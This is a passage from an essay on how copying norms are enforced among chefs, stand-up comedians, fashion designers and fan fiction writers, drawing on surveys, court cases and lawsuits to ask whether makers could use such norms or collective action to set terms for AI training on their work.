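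A chef who shares a secret loses some business, because a competitor can now use it too. The chef still gains overall if the colleague returns a secret worth more than the loss. Suppose a tip is worth €3,000 to the chef who receives it and costs the giver €1,000 in lost business. Two chefs who each give the other one tip a year would each gain €2,000 a year.

Now suppose one of them could earn €10,000 by copying the other's best dish. If only the victim stops swapping tips, the copier's losses take five years to match that gain. If nine other colleagues who would each have swapped a tip hear about it and stop too, the copier loses €20,000 a year, and the losses match the gain in six months. Because the punishment takes away future information, it deters only people who expect to need some. A chef who plans to retire in three months would still profit from copying.

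Some chefs who refuse a request expect to lose out as well. In the survey, 68 chefs who had refused a request said how they expected the colleague to respond. About a third of them (23) thought the colleague would be less willing to help them in future, and only 2 thought the colleague would be more willing. Of the 68 who said how they expected a colleague to respond to being helped, 4 expected less willingness and 22 expected more. In both cases most expected no change, usually because the two chefs already had an even record of favours.

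### Who gets away with it in Italy

Giada Di Stefano, Andrew King and Gianmario Verona, three management scholars, studied the same question in Italy with experiments. They asked eight Michelin chefs in Milan to help them write realistic stories in which a colleague asks for a recipe or technique, and then sent a survey to the head chefs of 2,529 restaurants. *How Italian Chefs Share Knowledge*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that about 21% replied and 492 surveys were complete. Because the colleague was invented, the chefs had no past refusal to justify, so the design avoids one weakness of the French survey. However, the chefs may not do what they said they would.

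The Milan chefs independently described almost the same three norms as the French. In the experiment, chefs were more willing to share with highly reputable colleagues, who had less need to steal and more to offer in return, and with colleagues whose conduct they could easily observe. They were less willing to share with competitors. *Kitchen confidential* (Di Stefano, King and Verona, 2014) concludes that norms matter but are "not complete substitutes" for other ways of protecting knowledge. One of those ways is to choose carefully what to share. Bocconi University's *Revealing Secret Recipes*, an account of the same work, contrasts a very innovative chef, whose recipe loses much of its value once someone copies it, with two chefs who share a style of cooking and both gain when it spreads.

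Their next paper, from 2015, looked at what happens after someone breaks a norm. According to Todesco's *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens*, it combined 23 interviews with a scenario experiment and 534 survey responses. The two papers probably draw on one survey, since 21.1% of 2,529 is also 534, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Chefs reported three ways to punish an offender: refuse to share knowledge again, stop helping out with missing ingredients or staff, and tell colleagues.

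Chefs didn't punish all offenders equally. They were 17.2% less likely to punish an offender with a good reputation and 18.4% more likely to punish one whose restaurant was nearby. They were also more willing to punish serious offences. Copying a signature dish could make a chef too angry to weigh the consequences, while misuse of a cooking technique, which most diners and critics never see, provoked a weaker reaction. Chefs named the community's response as the main drawback of punishing, because colleagues often treated the punishment as an offence. This contradicted the researchers' expectation that the community would back people who punish.

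In Bendor and Swistak's model, a norm survives because people who fail to punish a cheat lose their own friends. Some Italian chefs instead feared losing friends if they did punish, which is a problem for the theory. One way to avoid having to punish anyone is to share less in the first place, and willingness to share was 18.2% lower when a chef's inclination to punish was above the median. A norm meant to make sharing safe can therefore discourage sharing when enforcement is unpleasant.

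Distance matters for a related reason. A restaurant down the street competes for the same diners, which gives a chef reason to keep secrets from it, but its chef also finds it hard to hide a copied dish. Di Stefano, King and Verona (2017), in *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth*, tested which consideration matters more where restaurants cluster. They found that chefs there were more willing to share because they expected their neighbours to follow the norms. *Knowledge Transfer in Haute Cuisine* (2022), based on interviews with almost every Michelin-starred chef in Catalonia, also suggests that personal relationships encourage exchange.

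AI developers are in a different position on most of these counts. They are far away, and training is even harder to see than a cooking technique. The leading companies can also offer benefits such as work and licence fees to makers who stay on friendly terms with them. If makers behave like Italian chefs, they will be slowest to punish these companies, whose conduct matters most.

### What an AI developer needs from makers

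Even if makers were willing to punish developers, they would need something to withhold. A developer mainly wants copies of finished work, so once an illustrator has posted her drawings, the developer needs nothing more from her. Taking them down doesn't remove them from Common Crawl or from datasets that other people have already downloaded. A chef can serve a dish to the whole town and still refuse to explain it to a colleague, who has to ask. But a company can crawl the illustrator's page without asking, so she can't easily show a drawing to everyone except that company unless her website manages to block its crawler.

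Chefs publish recipes, often their best ones. Of the recipe information that Fauchart and von Hippel's respondents would reveal in public, 78% was of high value, compared with 26% of what they would tell anyone who asked privately. They published mainly to attract customers and build a reputation, much as an illustrator puts up a portfolio. But they often kept a new dish exclusive to the restaurant at first, and one interviewee said that the cookbook version may leave out "tricks" of technique and even some ingredients, so a colleague who has read the book still has a reason to stay on good terms with its author. A drawing or short story, by contrast, is complete when it goes online. An illustrator may keep sketches and working files that a developer might like to have, but the developer can train an image model without them.

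Some norms may not depend on secrecy. Borkenhagen (2017), in *Death of the secret recipe*, studied chefs in the "modernist cuisine" movement, who share their methods openly and cite one another. They reward each other with recognition, which they value because it comes from people whose opinion they respect. Similar recognition could support a norm of credit among AI researchers, who already cite each other's papers, but recognition from an illustrator matters little to a developer that doesn't need her approval.

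Makers can still withhold future work. Developers want new material because news, software and language keep changing, and because chatbots that search the web to answer questions need current reporting. This gives a newspaper some leverage, but most individuals have very little. Suppose a developer values a year's new illustrations at $10 million, and 100,000 illustrators each contribute an equal share. An illustrator who stops posting costs the developer $100, but she may lose thousands of dollars in commissions from clients who no longer see her work. If all of them stopped, they could cost the developer $10 million, but each would do better to keep posting while the others stop.

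The closest parallel to a chef's refusal is probably a professional's refusal to do paid training work. Developers hire programmers, doctors, writers and other professionals to produce examples and grade a model's answers, and for this they do need consent. A profession that felt strongly about training could treat such work as disreputable, but its members would have to turn down money, which chefs mostly don't have to do. Fauchart and von Hippel note that chefs apparently don't sell one another the right to copy a dish, so a chef whose colleagues have shunned him may be unable to pay them to cooperate again. A developer can raise its fee until enough people accept.

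## Do copying norms bind outsiders? Evidence from stand-up comedy

A comedian has to tell the whole joke to get the laugh, and anyone in the room can repeat it the next night. This makes stand-up a closer analogy than cooking to an illustrator's portfolio, since a chef can keep some techniques secret. Comedians still restrain copying among themselves, and they have also had to deal with copiers from outside the comedy-club circuit.

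Oliar and Sprigman interviewed nineteen working comedians by telephone, half of them chosen at random from a list on Comedy Central's website. The sample may not be representative, but the interviewees agreed on the main rules, and their accounts matched what comedians said in public. Oliar and Sprigman found no copyright suits between rival comedians. In 2008 a joke typically sold for $50 to $200 and a copyright lawyer charged between $150 and $1,000 an hour, so a $200 joke would pay for forty minutes with a lawyer who charged $300. Most thieves also reword what they take, and copyright doesn't protect the underlying idea. Two comedians can also think of the same joke independently. Between 2004 and 2006, four comedians told versions of a joke about who is going to build a wall on the Mexican border.

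### What comedians count as theft

Comedians treat taking someone's idea as theft even if the wording is new. One interviewee thought the idea of a joke about sex in a church was too general for anyone to own, but that if a priest catches the couple, both the joke and the idea belong to the comedian who thought of it. In a 1983 routine, Bill Cosby described a father who spends years teaching his son football, only for the son to greet his mother on national television. Carlos Mencia told much the same story in 2006 without repeating any of Cosby's phrases, and denied having seen the original. The interviewees all called it stealing, while Oliar and Sprigman thought a court could go either way. Artists who object to a model that imitates their style without reproducing any picture make a similar complaint.

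The rules about ownership are simple:

- Whoever comes up with the premise owns the joke, even if a friend supplies the punchline. Copyright law would make them joint authors.
- If two comedians arrive at the same joke separately, the first to perform it on television usually keeps it.
- Someone who buys a joke owns it outright, usually on the strength of a conversation, and the writer can't even claim credit for it in public.

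These rules make theft easy to recognise. If comedians could share a joke or license it to several people, hearing it from two of them would not show that either had stolen it, and most listeners would not bother to investigate. An artist who recognises her style in a model's output has the same difficulty, since the developer may have licensed her work or trained on her imitators.

Credit matters less among comedians than among chefs. Some interviewees thought that naming a joke's author on stage made the theft less serious, but others thought it made no difference. Robin Williams, who improvised and sometimes used other people's lines, was known for sending them a cheque when they complained. Most interviewees objected to paying afterwards, though many admitted that they would cash the cheque.

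### How comedians enforce the rules

A club may put eight or ten comedians on the same bill, and they watch each other, partly to catch thieves. A comedian who thinks a colleague has taken a joke normally talks to them privately first, explaining how long the joke has been in the act and who has heard it. Often one of them agrees to drop the joke. If that fails, the victim complains to other comedians, who may refuse to appear on a bill with the thief. Booking agents, many of them former comedians, may stop taking the thief's calls. One interviewee found that another comedian had performed ten minutes of his act word for word at a club in Akron. The interviewee told the audience and performed the same ten minutes himself to prove it, and the club fired the other man.

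Violence is rare but has some legitimacy among comedians. George Lopez boasted on the radio of punching Mencia over stolen material. None of the nineteen had taken part in a fight over a joke or seen one, though many had heard stories.

The system is weakest where other comedians aren't watching or can't influence who gets hired. Interviewees had heard that theft was more common on cruise ships and at corporate events. They also thought refusing to share a bill seldom worked against a thief more popular than the victim, because a club owner may prefer the comedian who draws a bigger crowd. Most of the audience doesn't care where a joke came from. The more optimistic interviewees estimated 10% to 20% cared.

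### Why the norm appeared when it did

Comedians did not always object to copying. In vaudeville, the variety theatre popular around 1900, they took each other's jokes freely. George Burns recalled that a theatre manager in North Dakota posted a list of about a hundred jokes already used there. Burns said that performers left those jokes out of their acts at that theatre, but all of them wrote the jokes down to use at the next one. When a comic record called *Cohen on the Telephone* sold more than a million copies, rival labels released exact imitations, and Oliar and Sprigman found no sign that anyone sued or threatened to. Comedians of the following decades, such as Milton Berle and Bob Hope, relied on delivery and large stocks of interchangeable jokes. Phyllis Diller kept more than 50,000 on file, and Berle joked about stealing material.

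The norm against stealing jokes began to emerge in the early 1960s, when comedians such as Mort Sahl and Lenny Bruce were turning to politics, sex and their own lives. Oliar and Sprigman argue that owning jokes had become more valuable and easier to enforce. If someone travelling east stole a vaudeville comedian's joke, the comedian could still tell it in the west, but a thief on television could spoil it for audiences across the country. Theft also became easier to detect. Comedy clubs, which spread in the 1970s and 1980s, put comedians on the same stage night after night, and a personal story is easier to recognise than a mother-in-law joke and harder to fit into someone else's act. Oliar and Sprigman think the norm and the new style encouraged each other, but they don't claim that the norm caused the style.

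This history gives some hope to people who want norms about AI training, because comedians tolerated copying for generations before they came to regard it as the worst thing a colleague could do. It also suggests that more harm from copying may not be enough to create a norm, because comedians became better at catching thieves over the same period.

### Who gets accused

The sociologist Patrick Reilly spent about five years among comedians in Los Angeles, performing and interviewing thirty of them. In one early routine, he joked about doctoring a video of a wedding at which he had officiated badly. A more experienced comedian took him aside, told him that *Saturday Night Live* had just done something similar, and advised him to build on the parts that were his own. Reilly describes most enforcement as similarly private in *Navigating Careers in Cultural Production Industries* (2016). Comedians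 also research new jokes and discard any that seem too close to someone else's.

Public accusations are rarer, and Reilly found that they depended on a comedian's standing among colleagues as well as on the theft. He compares several cases:

- Mencia's colleagues regarded him as a thief for years before anyone accused him prominently. He also annoyed them by pushing into shows unannounced and overrunning his time, and they thought his arena-sized success undeserved. Joe Rogan attacked him in interviews and then on stage in 2007, in a video that drew millions of views.
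- A little-known comedian whom Reilly calls "Troy" repeatedly performed five minutes of a dead star's material word for word. He had also bullied beginners and demanded money from them for stage time. Two newcomers drove him out of comedy with the help of a few respected colleagues.
- "Manny", a touring star whom his colleagues respected, had a private reputation for stealing material, but no widespread punishment followed.

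Accusing someone could also hurt the accuser. The Comedy Store in Los Angeles banned Rogan after his attack, and he says he lost his manager. Reilly thinks the comedian Marc Maron did more damage in 2010 with two calm podcast episodes, in which he interviewed Mencia and then two comedians who had once been Mencia's friends. None of the stolen jokes were Maron's, so he was harder to dismiss as a rival with a grudge.

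The *American Sociological Review* published a later version of this research in 2018. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Which comics are accused of joke theft?*, accusations are "not strongly coupled to jokes' similarity". Comedians who sell many tickets but have little respect from their peers are the most vulnerable, while those whom insiders consider authentic get the benefit of the doubt. It is hard to tell which is cause and which is effect, since a reputation for stealing presumably lowers a comedian's standing. But the seriousness of the copying alone does not easily explain the contrast between "Troy" and "Manny". Makers of training data might likewise need little evidence to condemn a developer they already disliked.

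### Who belongs to the group

Strandburg (2009), in *Who's in the Club?*, asks why comedians enforce the norm for each other. Anyone would object to losing their own joke, but it is less obvious why Rogan should care if Mencia takes somebody else's, since a comedian who respects the norm gives up using everyone else's jokes. She doubts that technology explains the change, because television also lets a joke's author reach most of the audience before a thief can.

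Strandburg explains the norm against copying jokes by looking at who enforces it, mainly established working comedians. By insisting on original material, they keep out people who can't write a steady supply of it, which leaves fewer acts to share the audience. The norm also raises the general quality of stand-up, which helps it compete with other entertainment. Strandburg compares the arrangement to a professional association that guarantees quality while limiting entry, and thinks it probably does the public little harm, since people who find comedy too expensive can watch something else. She admits that her explanation is "a bit of a 'Just So Story'", and no one has tested it.

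Her argument also explains why very famous comedians can ignore the norm. They no longer need the clubs, so they have less interest in keeping the trade healthy and less to fear from colleagues. Williams said he avoided clubs because he was tired of the accusations. Oliar and Sprigman worry that he suffered out of proportion to the offence, but Strandburg observes that he could probably earn a living without the goodwill of other comedians. Both could be right, since he may have found the disapproval painful even if it did little harm to his career.

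A norm against AI training could also work as a barrier to entry. Established illustrators who shun anyone using an image model would defend their work and also keep out cheaper competitors. Outsiders therefore have a reason to ask who benefits from the norm, as Rothman does about custom in general, even if the illustrators' objection is sincere.

### Copiers who don't need comedians

Comedians are an intermediate-knit group, and their sanctions work on people who want a place in it. Jordan Paris, a contestant on *Australia's Got Talent*, lost his prospects in stand-up when viewers learned that he had performed other people's jokes. In Pham's *Standing Up for Stand-Up*, an Australian manager says he would never work with Paris in any capacity. Pham contrasts Paris with Josh Ostrovsky, who posted other people's jokes on Instagram as "The Fat Jew". Comedians condemned Ostrovsky for years, but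 he had 9.5 million followers and companies paid him well to feature their products. He did not need club bookings, and most of his followers did not care who had written the jokes.

Pham interviewed several full-time comedians about the effects of such accounts. Most would keep writing, but they had to drop a joke once it had spread online, because audiences might think they had copied it from the internet. One repeatedly contacted a large account about a joke it had taken and got no direct reply. After he went to the press, the account credited him on Facebook, three weeks after the original post. By then it had published thousands of newer posts, and he said the credit "did virtually nothing". Others said prompt credit could help by bringing them new fans, although a joke often works badly in print and can make its author look unfunny.

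A similar account, FuckJerry, made larger concessions. It had about 14 million followers on Instagram and made money from advertising. In early 2019 Megh Wright, who covered comedy for the website Vulture, urged people to unfollow it, and many well-known comedians joined her under the hashtag #FuckFuckJerry. They also pressured its advertisers. Comedy Central, which had paid for promotion on the account, said it had no plans to do so again. The founder, Elliot Tebele, then announced that FuckJerry would post material only if it could identify the maker and had the maker's consent in advance.

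Without a court order, Tebele had in effect promised to move to opt-in, which is more than most makers have obtained from AI developers. The campaigners had some luck with timing, because his company was already in the news for promoting the Fyre Festival, a fraudulent music festival that had just been the subject of two documentaries. They also had an unusually good target, because anyone could see what the account posted and Comedy Central had strong reason not to offend comedians. The pressure changed FuckJerry's stated policy, but the company stayed in business and the account kept most of its followers.

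### Going to court

Comedians had used the law against outsiders long before social media. Oliar and Sprigman mention suits against a film company, a television network and a broadcaster. Jeff Foxworthy won a preliminary injunction in 1995 against a company that printed his "redneck" jokes on T-shirts, and in 2008 Jay Leno and several colleagues settled with a publisher of joke books. These defendants had money and didn't care whether comedians would share a stage with them.

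The finding that rivals never sue one another is now out of date. Alex Kaseberg, a freelance comedy writer, sued Conan O'Brien over five jokes he had posted on Twitter. Hopper (2024) explains in *Copyright Is a Joke* that the court dismissed the claims over two of them, which Kaseberg had not registered, but allowed the other three to proceed in 2017. One was about the quarterback Tom Brady, who had said he would give the truck he won at the Super Bowl to the man who won the game for his team. In both Kaseberg's and O'Brien's versions, the truck goes to the losing team's coach. O'Brien denied that his writers had copied anything and blamed coincidence, but he settled in 2019 after four years of litigation.

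Hopper also surveyed 21 professional comedians in New York. About a quarter said someone had stolen a joke from them, and none thought complaining privately to colleagues was enough to enforce the norm consistently. More than half were interested in more legal protection, but the vast majority were hesitant to sue. Many liked two solutions in between, enforcement by the clubs and a comedians' union. The sample is small and from one city, but it suggests even insiders see the norm as incomplete.

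Comedians have also sought payment from streaming services for the writing of their routines. The services pay separately for the writing and the recording of a song, but for comedy they generally paid only for the recording. Spotify removed albums by several prominent comedians in late 2021 during a dispute over this. In February 2022 a group that included the estates of Robin Williams and George Carlin sued the streaming service Pandora for using the written jokes without a licence.

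Carlin's estate returned to court in January 2024 over an hour-long special imitating his voice. The podcast *Dudesy* had released it and presented it as the work of an AI that had studied his material. His daughter Kelly condemned it publicly, and about two weeks after its release the estate sued for copyright infringement and for the use of his name and likeness. A spokeswoman for one of the hosts then said that the other host, not an AI, had written the script. The parties settled in April 2024, and the hosts agreed to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's voice or image again without the estate's approval.

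Because a human wrote the script, the case is weaker evidence about AI training than it first seemed. One of the hosts, Will Sasso, was a professional comedian, so the case also doesn't fit a neat division in which comedians shame insiders and sue outsiders. However, an estate can't punish anyone by refusing to share a bill with them. The estate also knew whom to sue because the special had Carlin's name on it, unlike most model output.

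In July 2023, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued OpenAI and Meta, accusing them of training models on pirated copies of their books, including Silverman's memoir *The Bedwetter*. A judge ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. In the OpenAI case, a judge dismissed several side claims in 2024 but left the central claim about copying, and in 2025 the case joined similar suits against OpenAI in New York.

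These lawsuits suggest that the plaintiffs did not expect disapproval alone to work, but the cases are a poor guide to comedians in general. Silverman had a published book and Carlin's estate had a catalogue of recordings, while most comedians have a set that changes every night and little money for lawyers. People also tend to sue when informal pressure has failed or looks hopeless, so a count of lawsuits leaves out the disputes that pressure resolved.

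Supporters of norms can reply that AI developers, like FuckJerry, have a public name and customers who might leave. This reply is most plausible for a developer that sells to film studios or broadcasters, because those customers need writers and performers and may not want to offend them. A developer that sells mainly to banks and software companies is less likely to lose customers because comedians object. FuckJerry's posts were also public, whereas much of what people know about Meta's training data came from the lawsuit. Court documents released in January 2025 showed that Meta employees had discussed using LibGen, a large pirate library, and then used it. Silverman and the other authors lost the fair use ruling, but their suit gave people who wanted to shame Meta far better evidence than they had before.

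## What happens where copying is allowed? Evidence from fashion

Clothing designers in the United States tolerate copying that could end a comedian's career. A chain store can sell its own version of a dress from a Paris runway, and people in the trade may call it homage as readily as piracy. In *The Piracy Paradox*, the legal scholars Raustiala and Sprigman (2006) asked why copying had not ruined the industry. According to figures from the early 2000s, American clothing companies took in $173 billion a year, nearly twice as much as book publishing, film and recorded music combined.

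US copyright protects a designer's sketch of a dress but usually not the dress. Clothes are useful articles, so copyright covers only decoration that can be separated from the useful part, such as a jewelled patch on a sweater, and not the cut of a sleeve. Trademark law protects the label. A design patent requires real novelty and takes more than eighteen months on average to obtain, by which time the season is over. European law does protect designs, but Raustiala and Sprigman argue that the industry behaves much the same there.

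### How copying can help the people copied

Their explanation is that copying makes clothes go out of fashion sooner, which they call "induced obsolescence":

1. Fashion-conscious people buy a new design partly because few others have it.
2. Other firms sell cheaper copies and variations, and the design spreads.
3. The first buyers lose interest, because the design no longer sets them apart.
4. They go looking for something new, and designers sell them the next design earlier than they could have without the copies.

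Ugg boots were a craze in late 2003, and by January 2005 a fashion writer was celebrating the end of the trend. The designer Miuccia Prada described the same cycle: "We let others copy us. And when they do, we drop it."

Copying also helps customers learn what is in fashion. When many firms imitate the same few designs, shoppers can see that this year's suits are slim or skirts are tweedy, and know what to buy. Raustiala and Sprigman call this "anchoring".

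They admit that copying may harm particular designers. But most designers also copy, and a house that sets the trend this season may follow someone else's next season. Since no firm can predict whether it will lead or follow, few push hard for a law against copying.

If cheap copies are good for business, a fashion house should want to make cheaper versions of its own designs. Some do, and Armani had as many as five lines at different prices, but most houses have far fewer. Raustiala and Sprigman leave the reason to future research. Perhaps many houses can tolerate copies without believing that copies help them.

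### Close copies and small designers

The extra sales don't necessarily go to the designer who lost the earlier ones. Suppose a designer makes $100 on each dress and copies cost her 200 sales, or $20,000. The copies also lead 500 of her customers to buy something new. If 300 of them buy her next dress, she makes $30,000 and is $10,000 better off overall. If only 50 do and the rest buy from other designers, she is $15,000 worse off, even though designers as a whole have sold 300 more dresses.

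Hemphill and Suk (2009), in *The Law, Culture, and Economics of Fashion*, object that the piracy paradox doesn't distinguish between two kinds of imitation. People want to join a trend while looking different from others who follow it. A designer who adapts the trend in her own garment lets them do both, while a firm that closely copies someone else's garment offers nothing new except a lower price. Hemphill and Suk argue that close copying reduces the reward for new designs, and that small designers suffer most because they have little to sell except the design, whereas a famous house can still sell its name. They would therefore ban close copies but let designers follow trends.

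Members of Congress introduced seven bills to protect fashion designs between 2006 and 2012, and none became law. Raustiala and Sprigman (2021) returned to the subject in *Faster Fashion*, after online retailers had made copying even faster. They argue that the freedom to copy drives the industry's creativity, and that the pollution and poor working conditions of fast fashion call for other remedies. They also quote a complaint from 1916 that copies appeared within 48 hours, so speed is not a new problem. The industry's continued success fits their theory but doesn't refute Hemphill and Suk, because a trade can grow while its small designers lose money. Sales figures for individual designers before and after their work was copied would be a better test.

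### Does AI training raise demand for new work?

The paradox depends on buyers who value a thing less once many people have it, so fashion's success with copying gives only limited support to the view that AI developers owe no consent. Some art has such buyers, and a picture style that image models have made very common may lose its appeal. The paradox applies much less to a translation, a product photograph or a piece of accounting software, because buyers mostly want these to serve a practical purpose.

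Even where buyers tire of a style, their demand for something new may not go back to illustrators. A clothing copyist has to wait for somebody to design next season's dress, but a client who is bored with one kind of AI-generated picture can ask the same model for another.

People whose work is used as training data also get less in return than designers do. A fashion house whose design is copied can copy another house's design the next season, but an illustrator gains from training on other people's pictures only if she uses the resulting model. Programmers are the most like fashion houses in this respect, because many whose published code trained AI coding assistants now use those assistants every day.

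Hemphill and Suk's distinction only partly supports the makers. A model that reproduces a photograph is copying closely, but one that produces new pictures in a popular style is doing something more like following a trend, which they would allow. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, its 2025 report on training, the U.S. Copyright Office judged that both were likely to cause harm. Near-copies can reduce sales of the original, and large amounts of similar material can "dilute the market" for it. The Office also saw strong claims to public benefit on both sides.

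There is some direct evidence that AI output replaces paid work. The economists Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied job posts on a large freelancing platform. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. These figures cover one platform and much weaker models than today's. They also don't show whether requiring consent would have made a difference, since a model trained entirely on licensed pictures might have taken the same jobs. But posts fell, whereas the piracy paradox would have predicted more demand for new work.

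### The Fashion Originators' Guild

American dress designers once tried to stop copying. In 1932 they set up the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, which protected its members' designs but apparently had no objection to copying from Paris. The Guild worked mainly through shops. If shops refused to stock copies, it would hardly matter whether copyists cared what designers thought.

*Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that ended the scheme, describes how it worked. The Guild had 176 garment manufacturers as members. In 1936 they sold more than 38% of all women's garments with a wholesale price of $6.75 or more, and more than 60% of those at $10.75 or more, so most shops had to stock some of their clothes. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, over half of them only because Guild members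 threatened to stop supplying them.

Guild members registered their designs with a central bureau. The Guild sent "shoppers" into stores to look for copies, and trial and appeal tribunals decided whether a garment was a copy. The Guild put the names of cooperating shops on white cards and the names of the others on red cards, and distributed both sets to manufacturers. It also audited its members' books and fined those who sold to a red-carded shop. One member paid $1,500, and the Guild warned that the next offender would pay $5,000. Some textile makers sold cloth only to garment makers who observed the boycott.

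This was close to a written version of the rule Bendor and Swistak found stable, since a manufacturer who kept supplying a red-carded shop became a target too. According to Raustiala and Sprigman, the Guild policed copying among its members effectively. But it didn't rely purely on a norm, because many shops had signed under threat. It also had rules unrelated to copying, including limits on discounts and a ban on selling to people who ran dress businesses from home.

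The Federal Trade Commission ordered the Guild to stop, and the case reached the Supreme Court. The Guild argued that copying was itself a wrong and that the boycott was a reasonable way to protect manufacturers, workers, shops and customers from it. In March 1941 the Court ruled against it. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Guild aimed to destroy a competing kind of business, and that the Commission had been right to refuse much of the evidence about the boycott's benefits. The boycott was illegal even though the Guild had not fixed prices, and it would have been illegal even if every state had outlawed copying. Black also objected that the Guild had become "an extra-governmental agency", with its own rules, courts and punishments.

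A year earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled against a similar guild of hat designers, although it accepted that copying caused them real losses. Designers now rely more on publicity. The Instagram account Diet Prada posts originals beside alleged copies, and makers sometimes publicize copying themselves. In 2016 the illustrator Tuesday Bassen accused the clothing chain Zara of copying her pins and patches. Zara's lawyers first replied that her designs were not distinctive enough, but after the story spread, Zara's owner suspended sales of the items.

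### Could makers refuse AI developers together?

An author or publisher acting alone can refuse to license work to an AI developer without breaking US competition law, but competitors who agree to refuse risk breaking it. In the earlier example of forty illustrators and a games studio, the boycott that made copying unprofitable could be illegal if the illustrators had arranged it together. Hollywood's writers could strike because US law largely exempts unions of employees from competition law, but freelance illustrators generally count as separate businesses.

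A norm is hard to classify under the law against restraint of trade, which requires some kind of agreement. Forty people who each avoid a studio because they disapprove of it have not necessarily agreed to anything. If they circulate a blacklist, sign a pledge and penalise members who break it, they begin to resemble the Guild. The makers' aims also matter. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants. Makers who want payment look more like the court-appointed defence lawyers it ruled against in 1990, who had jointly refused new cases until their fees rose.

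Publishers who decline to license their own copyrighted books would have some arguments that the Guild lacked. The Guild's members had no copyright in their dresses, and they punished shops for selling other firms' goods. But Black's remark about unlawful copying suggests that a legal right would not by itself excuse a joint boycott.

Collective licensing is legally safer. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that courts have found nothing inherently anticompetitive in an organisation that licenses many owners' works together, provided that customers can still go to each owner directly. Music licensing has worked this way for decades, though the two largest US societies that license public performances operate under antitrust settlements with the government. A common price list is therefore easier to defend if individual licences remain available than a pact in which owners agree not to deal individually.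 But small makers would get their leverage from the pact. The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* reports that OpenAI appeared to be signing one news publisher per country, usually the largest, which leaves the others little to bargain with.

The Authors Guild told the Copyright Office that antitrust risk stood in the way of collective licensing, while the Copyright Alliance pointed out that many licensing bodies already operate without an antitrust exemption. Two recent lawsuits by Elon Musk's company X leave the question open. Bloomberg Law's *X’s Antitrust Suit Targets Common Music-Industry Copyright Moves* (2026) reports that in January 2026 X accused music publishers of refusing to deal with it individually so that they could charge more as a group. Both sides dropped their claims in July, so neither won a judgment, according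 to The News International's *Musk’s X and Major Labels end multi-million-dollar music copyright dispute* (2026). X's separate suit over an alleged advertiser boycott failed in March. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that the judge held that X had not shown the kind of harm antitrust law covers, even if it had lost revenue. Customers who stop buying may therefore be in a stronger legal position than suppliers who jointly refuse to sell.

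Some politicians want to remove the doubt. In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate with AI companies as a group "without incurring antitrust liability". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Deborah Ross and three colleagues introduced in June, goes further. It would let small owners of music copyrights, such as those with less than $1 million a year in licensing revenue, agree to refuse AI developers altogether. It would not cover novelists or illustrators. The bill also needs redrafting, because one condition allows only musicians and streaming platforms to take part in the negotiations. Read literally, that would exclude most AI developers.

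An exemption would let makers withhold licences together, but that would hurt only developers who need one. The White House believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful without a licence, and it asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. If the courts agree, a joint refusal would mainly deny developers new or private material and anything makers can block crawlers from reaching.

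## Can a community set terms for training on its own work? Evidence from fan fiction

Fan fiction writers take characters from films, books and games and write new stories about them, which they usually publish for free under a pseudonym. Many use Archive of Our Own (AO3), a website that volunteers run for a US nonprofit, the Organization for Transformative Works. AO3 had 12 million users and 18.8 million works in late October 2026, by its own count.

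Most of these writers never asked the owners of the characters for permission. US law gives the copyright owner of a novel or film control over works based on it, so a fan story may infringe unless it is fair use, and courts have rarely considered whether fan fiction is. Copyright also does not protect the parts of a work that use someone else's material unlawfully, so a fan who wants to use copyright against an AI developer may first have to show that her own borrowing was lawful.

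### How fans treat one another

Fans who borrow freely from studios still have strict rules about borrowing from each other. *Creativity, Copyright, and Close-Knit Communities* (Fiesler and Bruckman, 2019) reports interviews with 15 people from fan communities on Tumblr and LiveJournal about their unwritten rules. According to Fiesler (2018), fans regard credit as essential, frown on making money from fan work, and consider it good manners to ask before reusing another fan's work. They enforce these rules by criticising offenders in public, for example by tagging a post "art theft".

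The fan fiction community's rule about permission is stricter than the law. Fiesler (2015) draws on 33 interviews from two studies to compare the rules for reworking another fan's story. Fair use requires no permission, and under site policy, people should follow the author's wishes if they know them. The community's norm is opt-in, forbidding the reworking unless the author has explicitly agreed.

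The ban on profit helps protect fans from the owners of the characters. Courts consider whether a use is commercial when they decide whether it is fair, and Georgia Tech reports that fans' arguments about what counts as profiting help keep them within the law. *Using social norms to regulate fan fiction and remix culture* (Hetcher, 2009) describes a norm against commercialising fan fiction, alongside competing norms among copyright owners about how much noncommercial use to tolerate. If one fan starts selling stories, an owner may become less tolerant of everyone else's. That risk gives fans a reason, which comedians mostly lack, to punish someone who breaks the norm even if that person took nothing from them.

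Tushnet (2007) argues in *Payment in Credit* that fans treat credit as a substitute for payment and control. A fan who writes about Captain Picard doesn't claim to have invented him and takes no money, and in return she expects the freedom to write what she likes. Her readers also reward her with recognition. But Tushnet's account fits how fans deal with studios better than how they deal with each other, because credit does not replace permission between fans.

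Fiesler and Bruckman's interviews predate the dispute over AI, but a developer who trains on fan stories without asking, sells access to the model and names none of the writers would break all the rules the fans described. The interviews are weaker evidence about AO3 as a whole, because people who discuss fan fiction on Tumblr probably know its customs better than people who only read it.

### The Archive's terms and its users' terms

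AO3 had to decide what to do about training before most websites did. After learning that Common Crawl was collecting its pages, AO3 added code in December 2022 asking it to stop. In May 2023, the Organization for Transformative Works' *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* set out the rest of the policy. AO3 limited how fast anyone, including researchers, could download stories, but it would not try to block all scraping, because that would also shut out search engines and the Wayback Machine, which preserves old web pages. It advised worried writers to lock their stories so that only logged-in users could read them. The organization's legal committee had told the U.S. Copyright Office that people should be able to opt out of training.

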